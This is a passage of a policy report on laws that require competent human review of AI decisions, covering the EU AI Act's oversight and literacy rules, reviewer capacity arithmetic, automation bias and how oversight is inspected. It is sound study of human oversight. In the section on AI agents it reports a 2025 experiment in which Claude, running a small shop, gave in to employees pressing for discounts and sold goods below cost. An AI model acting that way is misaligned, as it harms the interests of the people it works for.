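# Laws that require competent human review of AI, and whether there will be enough reviewers

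## What a human review rule requires, and why the number of reviewers matters

Laws in many fields let a machine take part in a consequential decision only if a competent person checks its output. Such a rule is an oversight mandate, which requires a person to supervise the system, check it or be able to overrule it. That person is the reviewer, whatever title the law uses.

US mammography rules specify who is qualified to read breast X-rays. Under the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, a physician must have a state medical licence, 60 hours of documented education in mammography, and either a specialty certificate from a body that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts or at least three months of documented training in reading mammograms. The American College of Radiology (ACR) adds that the physician must read 960 mammograms in every 24 months. These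 rules took shape in the 1990s, before the current wave of AI. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of software that can now flag likely abnormalities on a mammogram while a radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides on follow-up tests. The radiologist is the safeguard, which works only if the clinic can find a radiologist who has time to review the images.

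### Four forms of the duty

Some human review rules govern how AI systems are designed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, requires companies and others that develop and market high-risk systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring, face the Act's strictest requirements. A design rule like this leads to features such as a readable screen and a stop button, but it doesn't provide the staff to use them.

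Staffing is a separate duty that falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Article 26 of the same Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, but doesn't say how many. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who get their work through an app, goes a little further by requiring "sufficient human resources" for oversight. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Mondaq. US laboratory rules used similar wording years earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a laboratory that examines cell samples to have "a sufficient number" of qualified cytotechnologists. Such wording makes headcount a legal question even where the law sets no number.

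Some laws give people affected by a decision a right to human review. Schwemer and Koivisto give two European examples in *A Warm Body in the Loop*, a 2025 essay for Verfassungsblog. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers human intervention as a backup where the law permits fully automated decisions with serious effects. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, calls for "appropriately qualified staff" when a user complains about a moderation decision. Under rules like these, the number of reviewers needed depends on how many people ask for review, so a company may appear to have enough reviewers because few of its users know about the right.

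Finally, professionals are responsible for what they sign. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the example of lawyers, whose signature on a court filing certifies that its legal and factual contentions have support. Someone entitled to sign must therefore check each additional document.

The form of the duty affects what happens when reviewers run short. Baum and Laux distinguish a human who acts as a gate, who must contribute before any decision is made, from one who acts as a switch, who can step in while the system runs by default. A signing lawyer is a gate, while an overseer under Article 14 is, on their reading, a switch. If half the gatekeepers leave, either a queue forms or the rest work faster. When half the people acting as switches leave, the system keeps making decisions at the same pace with fewer people watching, so there may be no queue to warn anyone. Gates can also fail, because,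 as Baum and Laux point out, a person who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgment has not become an overseer.

### Who counts as competent

A law can define competence by function, as the AI Act does, stating what the reviewer must be able to do without naming a qualification. It can also define competence by credentials, as the mammography rule does, naming the licence, the training or the amount of practice. In principle, a law could also test performance directly by giving reviewers cases with known answers and counting their mistakes. When the FDA proposed its mammography standards, it acknowledged in the Federal Register (1996) that neither a national standard nor a continuing competency test for reading mammograms existed, so it relied on training and experience, measured in hours and case counts. A law can also leave competence undefined, as the GDPR does when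 it grants a right to human intervention without describing who must intervene.

How a law defines competence determines whether anyone can see a shortage of reviewers. Under a credential definition, a government can count licensed physicians, for example, and estimate whether there are enough of them. A functional definition gives it nothing comparable to count, and an employer under pressure can decide that more of its existing staff are competent. That flexibility is useful where no suitable profession exists yet, but it can also hide a shortage, because employers can fill every post with weaker reviewers.

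Competence has two parts. Subject competence is knowledge of the matter under decision, such as how to read a scan or assess a loan. Tool competence is knowledge of the particular system, especially how it fails. The mammography rules already require both in a modest way, because a physician needs eight hours of training before independently reading images from a new type of mammography, in addition to existing knowledge of breasts and X-rays (eCFR). In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight increasingly demands AI-specific skills, including an understanding of a model's behaviour and error modes, and note that domain experts and technical staff catch different problems.

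A reviewer who knows the subject also needs to know the tool. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. Their accuracy dropped significantly when they saw wrong machine recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations. The supervisor recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced over-reliance. The supply of usable reviewers is therefore limited to people who know the subject and have also learned the tool, which is a smaller group than the professional register lists.

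### Automation bias and nominal review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) treat it as a concept from outside the law that is now part of the AI Act's text. In a trial with 40 clinicians who read MRI scans for a torn knee ligament, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, according to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

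A review is nominal when the reviewer performs the required check without the scrutiny that could change the result. The opposite is meaningful human involvement, where the reviewer has both the ability and the authority to change the outcome. Automation bias is one cause of nominal review, but even a sceptical reviewer will produce it if they have only forty seconds per file or a manager who forbids overrides. Nominal review is hard to recognise from outside. The European Union's TechDispatch reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers might agree that often because the tool is good, or because they have stopped checking its recommendations.

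### The arithmetic of capacity

Suppose a public agency receives 60,000 applications a year. An AI system drafts each decision, and the law requires a qualified reviewer to approve every draft. A proper check takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer has 1,000 hours a year for checking once leave, meetings and other duties have taken their share. (The agency and all its figures are invented.) The number of reviewers it needs is:

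cases per year × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ hours per reviewer = 60,000 × 12 ÷ 60 ÷ 1,000 = 12

The agency employs exactly 12, and all is well. The table shows what two ordinary changes do to it.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cases per year | Reviewers employed | Reviewers needed for 12-minute checks | Minutes available per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| AI doubles the applications | 120,000 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
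| A third of the reviewers leave | 60,000 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Both | 120,000 | 8 | 24 | 4 |

Submissions could realistically double where anyone may submit, because applicants also have AI and can use it to write plausible applications with little effort. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. He also cites an analysis of more than two million preprints (research papers that authors post before peer review), in which authors who took up language models raised their output by between 24% and 89%. Naito excludes hospital diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from his argument, because the hospital controls the caseload that determines the volume.

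Hiring more reviewers may be enough for a one-off jump in workload, but steady growth is harder to handle. Naito shows that a workload that grows by a constant percentage each year eventually overtakes capacity that grows by a constant amount. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. His inequality requires that volume times review time not exceed the reviewers' available time, and he calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. It is hard to dispute as accounting, but nobody has measured well how fast volume, review time and available time grow.

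The situation in the third row of the table can arise without AI, because reviewers retire and fewer trainees may replace them. Reviewers can also fall out of practice. For example, a physician who reads fewer than 960 mammograms in 24 months no longer meets the US requirement. AI may add to the loss. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the automation of entry-level work to reduce the future number of people able to check machines. Too many cases can also drive volunteer reviewers away. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models academic peer review on the assumption that reviewers give time according to the scientific contribution they expect from it, and finds that beyond a certain point, making papers easier to produce can reduce the supply of review. Salaried reviewers are less free to withdraw, so this result only partly applies to them.

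In the last row, the agency needs 24 reviewers and has 8. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models review as a queue with random service, in which the chance that a claim gets verified equals capacity divided by the checking required. For the agency, that is 8/24, so one draft in three would get its full 12 minutes and the others would get none. But the law requires approval of every draft, so an agency that openly skipped two thirds of them would be in breach. It could instead let a backlog build up, which applicants would soon complain about, switch the system off, or have each reviewer spend 4 minutes on a draft instead of 12. Shortening the reviews would avoid a backlog and comply with the rule as written, because a human would still approve every draft.

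Reviewers also miss more errors after these changes. Suppose that 2% of drafts are wrong, that a 12-minute check catches 80% of the wrong ones, and that a 4-minute check catches half (these rates are also invented). At the start, there are 1,200 wrong drafts a year, of which reviewers catch 960 and miss 240. After both changes, there are 2,400, of which they catch 1,200 and miss 1,200, five times as many as before. The agency can count only the errors its reviewers catch, which rise by a quarter, so its annual report could suggest that review had become more vigilant. Even if a better AI system cut the share of wrong drafts to 1%, 600 bad decisions would still get through, two and a half times the original number.

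Real institutions behave roughly like this. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. The European Union's TechDispatch describes Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, where advisers had formal power to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories. Heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidelines kept advisers from using that power effectively, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Because time was only one of several obstacles, the case does not show how much the time available per file mattered on its own.

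A short check can also be a good one. If AI tools gather the evidence and point the reviewer to the doubtful passage, 6 minutes may achieve what 12 did before, and the agency in the second row has no problem. This is the strongest objection to the arithmetic, and it may well be right in some fields. But the log doesn't show whether a reviewer worked faster or checked less thoroughly. Finding out requires measuring what reviewers catch, for example through the periodic audits with deliberately inserted errors that Naito proposes.

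Inspectors mostly have less evidence to work with. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing works well for documentation or cybersecurity but cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says a regulator can observe that someone was assigned and trained, but that both are poor proxies for the ability to overrule a machine. An inspector who asks the invented agency only for proof of human review will receive 120,000 approvals, each bearing the name of a qualified reviewer. Caseload would be more informative, and *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable one.

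## The EU AI Act: oversight by people with competence, training and authority

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and under Article 26, deployers must find people to oversee them. Neither duty applies yet. Both were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The main reasons Parliament and the Council gave for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement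 authorities.

Even after those dates, the duties will apply only gradually. A system that was on the market before its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same type and model. A bank that buys a 2026 credit-scoring system in 2029 may therefore not have to provide any of the oversight described below, if the design hasn't changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

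### What providers have to build

The design duty in Article 14 extends to a system's screens and controls. Its purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as data quality and accuracy. Overseers therefore deal with the errors that engineers have failed to remove, which are likely to be harder to spot.

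Under paragraph 3, a provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For software that ranks job applications, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows what lowered a candidate's score, with a control for reversing a rejection. A measure for the deployer might be reading a sample of rejected applications each week. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

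Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column applies them to the hiring software, with invented details.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the software handles career breaks badly, and notice if it starts rejecting almost everyone from one university |
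| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank makes an ordinary application look better |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is a position among the applicants and not an 80% chance of success in the job |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Shortlist someone whom the software ranked near the bottom |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt automatic rejections when they go wrong |

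This paragraph places the duty on the provider, who must supply the system in a way that makes the overseer's five abilities possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can install a stop button but can't make a tired recruiter stay alert.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Good product design can supply much of the power and knowledge, but attention and motive depend more on the job. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, however good the vehicles' controls are.

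Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, object that the Act makes the provider identify oversight measures, although the deployer knows more about where and on whom the system will be used. The Act doesn't oblige the two to cooperate before first use, though providers must collect information about performance once a system is on sale. In one of the paper's examples, a deployer might want its staff to reach their own view before they see the system's output, to guard against automation bias, but can't organise the work that way if the provider's interface displays the output immediately.

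### Whom deployers have to assign

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the Act's main provision on the quality of overseers, but the Act defines none of these terms, although Article 3 defines dozens of others, including AI literacy. The Act also does not specify the degrees, licences or years of practice that overseers need.

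The recitals, which explain a European law but are not binding on their own, add little. Recital 73 repeats the requirement of competence, training and authority and links it to the measures that providers identify. Recital 91 singles out an adequate level of AI literacy, the subject of a separate duty in Article 4, as part of an overseer's competence. AI literacy concerns the tool, and neither recital mentions knowledge of the subject being decided, so nothing in the text expressly requires the person overseeing a credit-scoring system to know anything about lending.

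The word "necessary" could still set a minimum standard. Someone who can't interpret a credit score, or tell when it is absurd, lacks one of the abilities in Article 14(4), and a court could well hold that they also lack the necessary competence. This definition, assembled from two articles, is based on what a person can do, and it leaves each deployer to judge its own staff initially.

The Act sets no minimum number of overseers, except in one rule on biometric identification, and it has no workload cap or minimum time per case. The hypothetical agency that cut its checks from 12 minutes to 4 would not breach any numerical limit in the Act. Corrêa and colleagues accept that a law covering so many fields could hardly prescribe a fixed time, but argue that it could have required sufficient time for the system in question. The best legal basis for challenging rushed reviews is probably the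 requirement to give overseers "support", since an employer who allows ten seconds per file is arguably not supporting them. Nobody knows whether a regulator or court will read the word that way.

Article 26(3), however, preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures. That freedom presumably covers headcount, shifts and an overseer's other duties. Corrêa and colleagues argue that it also obliges the deployer to identify and test the oversight tasks before handing them to an employee, because only the deployer can specify what that employee is supposed to do. This is a sensible reading, but Article 26(3) contains no such condition.

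A staffing rule could also come from the provider. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. If the maker of the hiring software wrote that one trained recruiter should handle no more than 100 rankings a day, a deployer that ignored the limit would have a weak case, although it could cite its freedom under Article 26(3). Providers have little commercial reason to set such a limit, since it would make their product more expensive to use than a rival's.

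A recital of the 2026 law amending the Act calls on the European Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, "a sufficient number of permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise". The amendments contain no equivalent for the people who carry out human oversight of AI systems.

### What standards and guidance add

Technical standards might eventually define "competence" more precisely. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) mentions two relevant projects, a trustworthiness framework from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and an international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Both were still in development when the paper was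 written. In July 2026 the lateness of standards was still one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

The European Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They were due in February 2026, and it released a draft on 19 May, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave providers' requirements and deployers' obligations to later documents. They do settle one point that affects demand for overseers. Human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or area of use. A company therefore can't take its hiring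 software out of the high-risk category by adding a human overseer, who is required because the software is high-risk.

The amended Article 96 lists Article 26 among the provisions that the Commission's guidelines must cover, so the Commission should explain what "competence" and "support" mean. The amendment sets no deadline for that part of the guidelines. Langer and colleagues warn that, until the guidance arrives, small businesses may hold back from using AI because they can't tell what would comply, while other deployers may find that virtually any arrangement can pass as compliant.

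### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) is the only provision of the Act that sets a number of overseers. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing a face on camera with a database. It does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as automated passport gates. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, have separately verified and confirmed it. To limit the burden, Recital 73 says that the two may come from different organisations, that one of them may be the person operating the system, and that it can be enough for the system's log to record both verifications.

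The rule has a broad exception. It doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. A weaker safeguard still applies when police search recorded footage. Under Article 26(10), they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. One person's review might satisfy that requirement.

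How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented rates, that each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of the false matches that the system produces. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match only 9% of the time. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the figure could stay close to 30%. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more true matches, up to 36% if each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of them, and doubles the reviewing time that the deployer needs.

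Experiments on face matching suggest that individual error rates can be very high. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) studied a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. The software searches a database of passport photographs for similar faces, and a person decides whether any face on the resulting list is the applicant's. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work performed only as well as students, while specialist facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points.

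So the specialist examiners matched faces better, but daily experience made no visible difference. The comparison can't show how much of the examiners' advantage came from training, since their employer may also have selected people with a talent for faces. Either way, two employees who have operated the software for years may satisfy a loose reading of "competence" and still match faces no better than students.

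A later study, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), gives more support to using two people. It found that averaging the judgments of several forensic examiners was substantially more accurate than relying on one, but that combining one examiner with the best algorithm tested was more accurate than combining two examiners. The study averaged ratings of how likely two images were to show the same person, which isn't the same as requiring two people to confirm a match. The results still suggest that the lawmakers were right to want two reviewers, as long as both are skilled and work separately.

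In practice, the two reviewers of a face match may not both check it properly, because each could assume that the other will. When Gaube and colleagues applied a template for documenting oversight to a hiring case with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between the two.

Face matching at least has right answers, so a deployer could test its reviewers on pairs of photographs of people whose identities it knows and assign only those who do well, though the Act doesn't require this.

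### Whether people can do what the Act requires

Ben Green's 2022 survey, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the broadest objection to rules like Article 14. Green examined 41 policies from around the world, some of which restricted decisions made solely by machines, while others insisted on room for human discretion. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies may therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. He would place more of the burden on institutions to justify using an algorithm at all.

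Corrêa and colleagues, citing Green, report that people are usually poor at deciding when to disregard an automated output, and that an explanation of the output can increase their trust in a malfunctioning system. People also override correct outputs. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reviews the research and concludes that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because it should outperform human experts, then appoint the same experts to catch its mistakes.

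Oversight can still be useful, because an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy might prevent a few disastrous errors, which averages hide. Operators have caught machines' errors in documented cases, and some ways of arranging the work have improved results. Sterz and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the machine proposes a set of possible answers that is very likely to contain the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, restricting the choice in this way made the combined decisions more accurate. It would also save reviewers' time, because they would see only the doubtful cases, though a deployer under the AI Act would still need some way to catch cases where the machine proposes a single wrong answer.

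Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily, and treat it as something to design. They distinguish three goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and having people and the system achieve better results together than either could alone. Much of the discouraging evidence concerns the last and most demanding goal, whereas the aim of Article 14 is to reduce risk. They also spread the work over several layers, so that a radiologist might correct a single report while a safety officer looks for a decline in performance across thousands of them. An organisation using their template must write down who watches for what, with what authority and in how much time. They applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found gaps in the plans. This tested whether the template was usable, not whether it prevented harm.

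Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also starts from the finding that overseers are unreliable. Democratic governments have long assumed that officials are fallible and built checks around them, and Laux proposes principles for doing the same with the people who oversee AI.

Green and his critics disagree less than it first appears. Green's evidence shows that putting an ordinary employee next to a machine is a poor safeguard, and the replies show that selection, training, time and a well-designed task might make a better one. All of these cost money, and Article 26 leaves most of the spending decisions to the deployer. The policy brief *Human oversight done right* takes a stricter position. It recommends testing empirically whether human oversight is suitable for each high-risk application, and amending Article 14 to acknowledge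 that people often struggle to assess algorithmic recommendations. It also recommends giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions, because they have little chance of learning without it.

AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, make the problem worse. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without humans. They describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found good products and managed stock, but lost money over the month by selling metal cubes below cost and granting discounts to employees who pressed for them. Someone approving the discounts one at a time might have found each reasonable, even though together they contributed to the loss. Most agents fall under the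 Act's definition of an AI system, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they are not necessarily high-risk, so many will not need an overseer under Article 14.

### Why inspectors see procedure more easily than ability

An inspector can learn from documents who the overseer is, when they were trained and whether they may override the system. Langer and colleagues describe how a checklist could cover such facts. Possible items include whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has received adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Such a list costs little to use and two inspectors would complete it the same way, but a deployer could satisfy every item even if its overseer caught none of the system's errors.

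A reviewer's ability shows only when the system is wrong, which seldom happens with a good system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hiring software makes serious errors in 1% of cases and a recruiter reviews 1,000 cases a month, so ten cases a month contain errors. Suppose also that a strong reviewer catches 80% of errors on average and a weak one catches half. In any given month, the weak reviewer still has about a one-in-six chance of catching seven or more of the ten, which would look respectable. The inspector also has no list of the ten errors to check against, because a company that had one wouldn't need the reviewer.

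Bauer adds that overseers lose the ability to overrule a machine when the machine is good, because they get so little practice. An overseer who was certified on appointment may therefore no longer have the skill.

The alternative is to test people directly. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. Researchers can plant the faults, so they can include a hundred instead of ten. Such tests are expensive and need people trained in experimental psychology or in how humans use computers. Results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, because each software update or new employee could change the outcome.

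Some duties can't be tested. An overseer is supposed to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, but there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Without an agreed right answer, a tester can't mark the overseer's response as correct. As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test if the results are unclear. They also warn that companies can justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

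Many systems will go on sale without anyone outside the company checking their oversight design. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve independent assessment bodies, so the maker of hiring software assesses its own compliance. Once a system is on sale, national authorities can investigate, and deployers must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs might show how long each review took and how often reviewers disagreed with the system, depending on what the provider chose to record. Authorities could use this information to look for overloaded reviewers.

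### Judges as overseers

Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, considered the skills, motivations, biases and professional responsibilities that judges would bring to overseeing high-risk AI systems in court, and concluded that the task is too big for them alone. Yet when a court uses such a system to support its decisions, the judge who reads the output is the obvious overseer. Judges should be among the strongest candidates for the role, because they have long legal training and the law protects their authority to decide.

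A judge, who sees one case at a time, may not notice that a tool for estimating the risk of reoffending is slightly too harsh on one group of defendants. The bias may become clear only across thousands of cases, so detecting it takes access to the combined data and someone who can analyse it. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that judges may not fully control these tools and should therefore share the responsibility with others. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that deal with both the systems' design and the review of their results. Those bodies would need people who understand both court decisions and software, and the courts would have to recruit them in addition to judges.

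## The EU's AI literacy duty and how it was weakened in 2026

The AI Act also has a training rule, Article 4, that covers many more people than the overseers of high-risk systems. It concerns the AI literacy of everyone who works with AI for a provider or deployer, whether the system ranks job applicants or drafts marketing emails. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, so employers can already breach it. Article 26 doesn't apply yet.

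Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition includes people affected by a system, such as job applicants, but the duty in Article 4 covers only an organisation's own staff and others who operate AI on its behalf. The definition describes competence loosely, by what it allows people to do, and sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test.

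### From "ensure" to "support"

The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". This set a target, although an organisation that did its best and missed it would still have complied. In the version in force since 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union require only measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They added that organisations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

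| | Original Article 4 | Commission's proposal | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Providers and deployers | The Commission and member states | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure literacy, to their best extent | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure literacy | Take measures to support the development of literacy |
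| Level to aim for | "Sufficient" | "Sufficient", but only as something to encourage | None specified |

Suppose an insurer gives its claims staff a one-hour online course, and afterwards half of them still don't know that a chatbot can invent facts. Under the original text, an inspector could have asked whether the staff's AI literacy was sufficient and whether the insurer could have done more to improve it. Now the insurer can reply that the course supported the development of literacy and that the law doesn't require a particular result. A course that ignored what staff already knew or whom the system affected would be harder to defend, because both versions of the law require organisations to consider these things.

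The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further. It would have removed organisations' duty and instead required the Commission and member states to encourage them through training opportunities, information and other non-binding initiatives. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a negotiating draft of 12 February, kept this model. It also gave a role to the European AI Board, made up of member state representatives, and added a reminder that the separate training and competence duties for high-risk systems still applied.

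Europe's data protection authorities had already objected in January. The EDPB, the board of national authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, recommended keeping the duty on providers and deployers (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They said any new task for governments should complement that duty, not replace it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they reasoned that AI literacy helps people protect fundamental rights throughout a system's life and supports compliance with the law.

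The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that member states disagreed. Slovenia wanted binding obligations for all AI systems. Estonia welcomed more public support but opposed shifting responsibility away from organisations, and Belgium insisted that responsibility be shared. Germany, however, complained that Article 4 had caused businesses too much uncertainty. It asked for a recital on the importance of literacy to replace the legal duty, along with practical guidelines and free online courses. Spain had no objection to the draft.

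The final text, which Parliament adopted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, falls between these positions. Organisations still have a duty, but it no longer requires them to aim for any particular level of literacy.

### The reasons in recital 8

The official reasons, given in Recital 8 of the amending law, are that stakeholders' experience had shown that "stringent obligations" to ensure sufficient literacy didn't suit every provider and deployer, and that data indicated an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The recital doesn't identify the data. It also calls AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", which is an equally good argument for keeping the obligation.

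The complaint about unsuitability is hard to reconcile with the original wording. The phrase "to their best extent" already allowed a bakery to do less than a bank, and both had to consider their staff's experience and the setting in which they would use the system. Estonia made a similar point when it suggested that governments help small firms in particular and said the solution didn't have to be one-size-fits-all.

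Germany's argument about uncertainty is better. A firm with five employees and one chatbot could not have known what level was "sufficient", and might have paid a consultant for a course it didn't need. Lawmakers could have addressed this with guidance on what "sufficient" meant. Instead, they removed the word from the duty, which gives firms more certainty by requiring less of them.

### What public bodies must now do, and what compliance looks like

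The Commission and member states must now "support and facilitate" organisations' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized enterprises. Recital 8 mentions training opportunities, information and exchanges of good practice. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply on the Act's online information platform. The AI Board must adopt recommendations that set common objectives, but it addresses them to the Commission and member states, so they don't bind employers.

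Article 4 sets no deadline for any of this and provides no money. During the negotiations, Poland asked the Commission for training materials and suitable funding, while Sweden wanted governments to work within existing resources. Portugal feared that literacy standards would differ from country to country and wanted the Commission to specify minimum elements for training, but the final article contains no such minimum.

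The existing guidance was written for the original duty and already demanded little. In its questions and answers on Article 4, the Commission says that organisations don't need to obtain a certificate or measure their employees' knowledge, and that they can keep an internal record of training. It does expect them to consider which systems they use, how risky those systems are and what their staff already know. For example, employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should learn that it can make things up.

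The Dutch data protection authority suggests a repeating cycle in which an organisation identifies its AI systems and the people who work with them, sets goals according to risk and role, carries out the training and evaluates the results. The evaluation could show whether a reviewer has learned to spot errors, but the new Article 4 doesn't expressly require an evaluation.

Enforcement was uncertain even before the change. Article 99 of the Act, which sets maximum fines, doesn't list Article 4 among the duties it covers. In its comments to the Council, France warned that people could take such gaps to mean that a breach carries no fine, and asked for clarification that member states may set their own fines. Portugal also found the proposed version of Article 4 unclear on supervision.

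### What literacy adds to the supply of reviewers

AI literacy is mostly general competence with AI tools. If a hypothetical hospital with five radiologists trained all 400 of its staff to understand AI, the training might make those five better reviewers. Training the other 395 could also be useful, since a receptionist might notice that a booking system keeps rejecting certain patients, but it would not enable any of them to check a scan.

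The danger for oversight is that employers will treat a certificate from an AI course as proof that an employee is qualified to review AI decisions. Such certificates are much cheaper to provide than the training of a loan officer or doctor. Estonia told the Council that AI literacy ranges from general awareness for citizens to more advanced skills for professionals who oversee AI, but Article 4 uses one term for the whole range.

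Employers will have to meet a stricter standard for high-risk systems. The 2026 law left Article 26(2) unchanged, so deployers will still need competent overseers once that article applies. The new sentence about not guaranteeing anyone's level of AI literacy refers only to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, so a bank couldn't use it to excuse an overseer who doesn't understand the bank's credit scores. Recital 91 still includes adequate AI literacy in an overseer's competence, even though Article 4 no longer sets a level.

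The Council's February draft would have included a reminder of this in Article 4 itself, and Austria wanted to turn the reminder into a duty to ensure adequate training for staff who work with high-risk systems. The final text includes neither. The omission probably has no legal effect, but a manager who reads only Article 4 could conclude that a short course is enough for everyone.

Outside the high-risk categories, Article 4 is the only general training rule in the Act. The Act would allow an office worker with an hour's instruction in AI and no legal training to check a chatbot's summary of a contract.

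### Whether training protects against wrong outputs

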